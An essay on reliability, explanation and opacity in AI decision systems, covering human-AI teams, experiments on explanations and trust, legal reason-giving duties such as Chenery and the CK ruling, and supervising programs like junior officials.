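Any belief comes from many kinds of process at once. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that a reliabilist has to say which kind matters. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes they are looking at a computer. The belief comes from eyesight, from eyesight in good conditions, and from eyesight in good conditions at that particular place and time. These processes may be reliable to different degrees.

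The same problem arises for a hospital that wants to know whether a network is better than a doctor. Suppose both have diagnosed the same 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Doctor right | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| 900 adults | 810 (90%) | 855 (95%) |
| 100 children | 85 (85%) | 60 (60%) |
| All 1,000 | 895 (89.5%) | 915 (91.5%) |

The network is more reliable overall, but the doctor is more reliable with children. Hatherley thinks there may be no obvious reason to prefer one such comparison to another.

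For a nine-year-old, though, the hospital has an obvious reason to use the figures for children. It is harder to know when to stop narrowing the group. The hospital could look only at children with the same symptoms, then only at those who also have a family history of the disease. Each group resembles the boy more closely but contains fewer patients. The narrowest group contains only the boy today, for whom the network is right either 100% or 0% of the time, and nobody knows which. A sensible compromise is to narrow the group by facts that doctors have reason to think matter, and stop while there are still enough cases to count. This doesn't solve the philosophical problem, because it depends on what the doctors know and how much data they have, but it is often good enough for deciding what to believe.

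The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes *global* reliability, across many or all uses of a process, from *local* reliability, in situations closely related to the present one. A barometer can be globally reliable and still mislead someone who carries it up a mountain. Durán suspects that a similar problem affected Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States but adds that reports found many of IBM's claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgments of local doctors. This disagreement doesn't show whether the system or the doctors were right.

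### When the doctor and the network disagree

Suppose a doctor recommends one treatment and a network recommends another. The doctor could ask a colleague who disagreed to explain why, but the network may give no reasons that the doctor can examine. Reliabilism suggests following whichever is more reliable. Hatherley objects that people often don't know which is more reliable, and in 2025 he doubted that anyone had clearly shown a system to be better than experts in more than a few cases, if any. There are clearer examples now, such as the Google DeepMind model whose forecasts of storm tracks have been more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's.

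An overall success rate can mislead even when the answer is known. Suppose the doctor and the network answer a yes-or-no question about another 1,000 adults, such as whether each has a certain disease. The doctor is right 90% of the time, the network is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both right | 855 |
| Only the network right | 95 |
| Only the doctor right | 45 |
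| Both wrong | 5 |

The doctor and the network disagree about 140 patients, and the network is right about 95 of those, or 68%. So a doctor who disagrees with a network that is right 95% of the time should not be 95% sure of being wrong. If the doctor's mistakes and the network's are not independent, the 68% figure could be much higher or lower. The hospital can measure it by keeping a separate record of disagreements.

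The table also shows how well the doctor and the network could do together. If the doctor always defers to the network, 950 patients get the right answer. If the doctor could somehow tell who was right whenever they disagreed, 995 would. But if the doctor settles disagreements effectively at random, only 925 will, fewer than with the network alone.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. These teams often did better than people alone, but on average they did no better than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone. They did worse on prediction tasks and better on creative tasks, such as making images or writing text. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence didn't reliably help.

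Ferrario and colleagues conclude that a patient should care about how reliable the doctor and the network are together. If the team has often made fewer errors than either alone, that is evidence that the team is reliable, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Two very poor judges can do better together and still be poor, and no team can beat a network that never makes a mistake. People can also calculate this record only after they learn the right answers, so the doctor can't use it to decide which judgment to trust about today's patient.

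### Knowing that something is so and understanding why

A pharmacist tells a customer not to eat grapefruit while she takes her cholesterol pills. The pharmacist is reliable, so the customer now knows that grapefruit and these pills are a bad combination. If the pharmacist adds that grapefruit blocks an enzyme that breaks down the drug, the customer also knows the reason, but she may not understand it. If she does, she can work out that the drug will build up in her blood, and that grapefruit may cause the same trouble with another drug that depends on the same enzyme.

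The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, such as following an explanation, giving it in one's own words, and applying it to similar cases. Beisbart draws on her work when he defines a method's opacity by how hard it is to both know and understand why its outcomes arise. On this view, a person can gain knowledge simply by believing a reliable pharmacist or the output of a reliable network, but a track record doesn't give them understanding, which takes more work.

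An explanation can give understanding without being perfectly accurate. Catherine Elgin argues that scientists understand gases partly through a model that assumes molecules take up no space, which is false but close enough to the truth for many purposes. A simplified account of a neural network might help in the same way. Emily Sullivan goes further and argues that people can gain understanding from a model that remains opaque, as long as they have good evidence connecting it to what they want to understand. We lack that evidence for the face classifier, so even an explanation of every weight in it would not help us understand crime.

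Duede gives two examples in which opaque networks led scientists to understand something new. In one, mathematicians suspected that the geometry of a knot was related to its *signature*, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Three of the measurements mattered most. The mathematicians used them to guess a formula, found exceptions, revised it and proved the new version. The proof doesn't use the network, so people can check it without trusting the network or knowing how it works.

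The other example is predicting where aftershocks will follow a large earthquake. The existing theory had an AUC of 0.583, where 0.5 is no better than chance, while a neural network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress in the ground, which geophysicists had not thought relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. They could then use those quantities to improve the theory and test it in the usual ways.

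Duede concludes that opacity matters much less when scientists use a network to discover an idea than when they treat its output as a finding. This is convincing for discovery, because a bad idea wastes some time but scientists still have to test it. The claim about findings is harder to accept, because Duede thinks that past accuracy usually falls short of what scientists require to justify a finding. Weather centres now issue forecasts from neural networks, and the main reason to believe those forecasts is how well earlier ones matched the weather. A forecaster can be justified in predicting that a storm will turn north tonight, and still have to study the winds around it to understand why.

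## Who needs to understand, and for what

A family deciding tonight whether to leave the coast needs a forecast they have good reason to believe, and the forecasters' track record can give them that reason. They don't need to study the winds, but if the forecast turns out wrong, the engineers who have to find out why will need to understand a lot more. Danzig likewise thinks people should accept opacity in some roles and resist it in others. He describes four roles, which a refused phone contract can illustrate. Say a credit agency's program gives a customer a low score, and the phone company turns her down.

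- The customer is a *subject*. The score affects her, and she did not choose to deal with the agency. Danzig thinks subjects seldom care how such a system works as long as it treats them well. When it doesn't, they mostly resent that it took so little account of their circumstances.
- The phone company is a *user*. It relies on the score much as a driver relies on an automatic gearbox, and Danzig thinks opacity hardly matters to users. Car designers hide the complexity of a gearbox on purpose, and drivers like it that way.
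- A clerk who weighs the score against other facts, such as a letter from the customer's new employer, is a *partner*. Danzig's example is an officer whose computer identifies an approaching aircraft as hostile. Before firing a missile, the officer has to consider whether there is a war on. Danzig wants partners to tolerate little opacity, because they must know the strengths and weaknesses of the machine's data and processing.
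- The agency's engineers and the authority that regulates it are *overseers*. They have to find faults and prevent disasters, so Danzig wants them to distrust the system and to understand as much of it as they can.

A credible result is enough for some of what these people have to do, but not for all of it.

| Role | What credibility alone doesn't allow | What the person needs to understand |
|---|---|---|
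| Subject | Contesting a particular result | Which facts led to it, and what would have changed it |
| User | Noticing that the track record no longer applies | The conditions in which people tested the system |
| Partner | Knowing when to override it | Where it tends to fail, and what it leaves out |
| Overseer | Repairing it and foreseeing new failures | Enough of how it works to find the cause of a failure |

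Danzig underestimates what subjects need. If the agency's program is right about 99% of customers, the phone company can reasonably act on its scores. But a customer in the other 1% has to show that her score is wrong, and the program's record is only evidence that it is probably right. Danzig prefers "empathetic AI" that takes more of her life into account, and he admits that this would reduce her privacy. Telling her the reason for her score would not reduce her privacy, and she could then supply the missing fact herself, as people could have done if Robodebt's notices had explained the averaging.

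He is mostly right about users. The phone company loses little from one wrong score, and it can change agencies. But he also observes that users stop worrying about opacity as a system becomes familiar, and familiarity explains their trust without justifying it. In 2007, investors were very familiar with top credit ratings, many of which turned out to be wrong.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

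A partner can sometimes override a system without understanding it. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine a security program that flags a man as a threat. A guard checks the video and sees that he is unarmed. The guard doesn't need to know why the program made the mistake, because the video is separate evidence. Wood and Rebera warn that putting a person in charge is not enough, since that person may be too slow to intervene, as in high-frequency trading, or too ready to defer to the machine.

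Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares people who work with AI systems to dog handlers, who can work with an animal without fully understanding its mind. He separates trust in a system's performance from moral trust. A targeting system may hit vehicles very reliably without taking account of the civilians standing next to them, so its record of hits is no reason to leave judgments about civilians to it.

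The clerk with the employer's letter has a harder problem than the guard, because the clerk will count the customer's new job twice if the program has already allowed for it. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, therefore considers explanations critical to any system that lets officials override a program, though he also sees reason to think that overrides produce no better results than the program alone.

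Researchers have tested whether explanations help by giving people the same predictions with and without explanations. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression. The regression used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some people saw its formula while others saw only its predictions.

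People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, where people would on average have done better to copy it. The model also added $350,000 for every bathroom, which gave an absurdly high price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw a formula, including the $350,000, were worse at correcting this mistake and stayed closer to the model's price than those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to take in, because the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

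Other early studies had been more encouraging, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with it more often therefore also made them more accurate, and they would have done better still by copying it every time. Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 users.

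In one task, people decided whether a beer review was positive. People working alone got 82% right, and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, they got 88%. On beer reviews and law school admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

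These results are a good reason to distinguish trust from credibility. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, so one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Even a much stronger correlation would show only that people trust systems more when they explain themselves, and people may be wrong to trust them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), an experiment with a chatbot that answered questions about a model, suggests that people relied on the model too much partly because they understood it better and trusted it more. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, adds that people may still not trust a reliable system with a clear explanation, because trusting it means deciding to act, and that decision depends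 on what they stand to lose.

Language models can write explanations that are much easier to read than a formula, but these don't necessarily help people make better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make judgments such as whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. None of the explanations meaningfully changed people's accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came when the AI was wrong. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2022 meta-analysis which found that older kinds of explanation often don't improve decisions either.

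*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exception. People answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Those who saw only its predictions got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%. With explanations, people recovered from 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% without them. The explanations may have helped because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, whereas a short profile of a student isn't enough to check a prediction that the student will pass. But that can't be the whole reason, because explanations by experts helped much less in the same study, and Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from them on similar questions.

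In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to very difficult science and mathematics problems. The graduates could not easily check the answers, and half of the answers were wrong. The last column here follows from the paper's other figures.

| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
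|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | about 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | about 58% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | about 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | about 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But in their data, an argument for the answer persuaded far more people when the answer was right. They also write that explanations increased false trust, which they measure as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that measure, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Arguments both for and against the answer look the most promising, but with only 25 people in each group, a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

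Partners may get more from evidence than from an explanation of how the AI reached its answer. In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that the evidence behind an answer mattered most to people, whether or not they also saw an explanation. People used explanations mainly to judge where the AI might be less reliable.

### Reasons the law requires

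Subjects often have a legal right to reasons, even if the reasons improve nobody's judgment. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires a federal agency that denies a written request to state its grounds briefly. Courts can then review the decision, though fairly leniently. As Bell explains, many decisions need only avoid being "arbitrary and capricious". But under the *Chenery* rule, a court judges an agency only on the reasons the agency gave when it decided.

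The rule comes from a dispute over the reorganization of a utility company. Its managers had bought shares while the reorganization was under way, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The SEC said earlier court decisions required this. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that they didn't and sent the case back, without considering whether the SEC might have had a better reason. The SEC then reached the same result based on its own experience with such companies, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

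*Chenery* therefore requires a justification that a judge can follow, and a complete list of a neural network's weights would not provide one. An agency might argue instead that people with a certain score usually turn out to be ineligible. Bell thinks courts would probably reject a rule based on such a correlation if nobody could make sense of it, even if it predicted well. As an example of a baffling correlation, he imagines a program that predicts people's taste in shoes from the fruit they eat at breakfast. By contrast, a 1960 rule grounded airline pilots at 60, and although many older pilots had healthy hearts, anyone could see why age mattered.

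Here correlation itself is the obstacle. A rule that refused benefits to everyone who buys pears would be easy to understand, but a court would still want to know why buying pears should affect eligibility.

A language model could write a sensible reason for almost any refusal. If the agency's lawyers first offered that reason in court, the judge could not uphold the refusal on that basis under *Chenery*. But if an official read and adopted it before deciding, it could count as the agency's reason, even if the program's score had depended on something else. The judge could tell whether the reason was good without learning what had produced the score.

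European law requires an explanation closer to what the program did. An Austrian phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because of an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled that people in her position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be clear enough for them to understand and challenge the decision.

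The agency doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, and the court said a complex formula would not be an intelligible explanation. It might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that some information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see. An agency can't avoid these duties by saying the phone company made the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court had ruled in 2023 that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

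Telling CK what would have changed the result is close to making it comprehensible. Feature attribution can't be relied on for this, but the agency can rerun its program with different data. If the pass mark is 60 and CK got 55, the agency might find that she would have got 61 after two more years at her address, or 63 without a missed payment on her record. If she never missed a payment, she knows what to dispute. But the agency could truthfully mention only her address, and then she would not learn of the error. So she also needs to know which data the program used. A fluent explanation by a language model would not be enough unless somebody had checked that it matched what the program did.

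### Disclosing what goes into a price

If the phone company's shares fell by 5% the next day, nobody would owe its shareholders an explanation. The law instead requires companies to publish accounts in a standard form and to announce important events. Danzig notes that the United States created the SEC after the crash of 1929 and passed stricter rules after the internet bubble burst. These rules reveal some of the inputs to a price, but not what else traders know or how they arrived at their offers, so the price remains unexplained.

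This works reasonably well because an investor can act on her own judgment. If she reads the accounts and thinks the shares are worth more than their price, she can buy some without finding out why other people disagree. But CK can't calculate her own credit score and use it to get a phone.

Danzig expects similar disclosure rules for important machine learning systems. He quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who says of such systems that "we no longer have source code—we have source data". An overseer could learn from a description of a hospital model's training data that nearly all the patients with asthma had received intensive care, but one of those patients would learn very little from it about his own result.

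### Can an opaque decision be legitimate if it is more accurate?

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a stolen vehicle. The judge gave him six years in prison, partly because COMPAS, a program that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, had rated him a high risk. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could examine how it reached that rating, because the company that made it treated the algorithm as a trade secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence.

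Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, accepts that in some fields good results can justify a process nobody understands. A drug that does well in trials can go on sale even if its mechanism is unclear, and patients can decide for themselves whether to take it. He argues that a court's decision is different because its legitimacy depends on the reasoning as much as on the answer. He also worries that opacity protects bad decisions from scrutiny and can hide forbidden grounds, such as race.

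People who defend accurate but opaque decisions can reply that a less accurate system is also unjust to everyone it misjudges. Courts already accept some verdicts without reasons, since juries, as Chesterman acknowledges, don't have to give any. The complaint that a program treats people as members of a group applies equally to the rule that required pilots to stop flying at 60.

Part of this disagreement is about facts. Suppose 1,000 families are entitled to a benefit, and an opaque program wrongly refuses 20 of them while a readable rule wrongly refuses 50. If all the refused families appeal, those refused by the rule know the reason and might win 45 of their 50 cases, while those refused by the program don't know it and might win only 5 of their 20. The rule would then leave 5 families without their money and the program would leave 15. But if an official examined every appeal from the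 beginning and ignored the program's answer, 18 of the 20 might succeed, and the program would leave only 2 families without their money. A fresh hearing can therefore make up for a missing explanation, though it costs more.

No such count will satisfy someone who thinks a person facing prison is owed a reason. That view is much more plausible for a prison sentence than for a place in a queue. The US Social Security Administration has used a model to predict which disability claims will succeed, so that it can deal with those first. A judge still decides every claim, so a wrong prediction can keep someone waiting but doesn't determine whether they get the benefit.

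### Supervising a program like a junior official

Danzig wants overseers to treat an intelligent machine much as an office treats a new clerk. They should delegate power only on conditions, keep reviewing what the system does, and widen or withdraw its authority as they gain experience. A benefits office might first let a program recommend decisions, then let it approve simple claims alone, and take that permission away if random checks found too many errors.

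Supervising a system as one would a clerk suits opaque systems, because a supervisor can't observe a clerk's reasoning either. It also requires many skilled people. In 2022 Danzig described spending on the technology in tons, on training its users in pounds, and on training its regulators in ounces.

Supervisors have trouble catching mistakes that nobody reports. If a wrongly refused family doesn't appeal, the refusal looks correct in the records, so somebody has to pick cases at random and investigate them independently. A new version of a program should start its probation again, since the old version's record may not apply to it. To foresee a new kind of failure, rather than learn of it after it has begun, supervisors have to know something about how the system works and the cases it will handle.

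Danzig also worries about speed, because societies had centuries to learn how to control officials. Suppose a clerk decides 50 claims a week and gets 2% of them wrong, and then the error rate rises to 6%. A supervisor who checks all 50 will find about three mistakes a week instead of one. But even at the old rate, three or more mistakes would happen by chance about one week in 13. After four weeks the supervisor has found about 12 mistakes in 200 claims, which would almost never happen at the old rate. By then the clerk has made about 8 more mistakes than usual.

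If a program decides 10,000 claims a week and the supervisor still checks 50 of them, the supervisor also takes about four weeks to notice the same change, and by then the program has made 1,600 extra mistakes. To notice within a day, the office would have to check about 200 claims a day. That would take 20 clerks, a tenth of the number needed to decide all the claims by hand.
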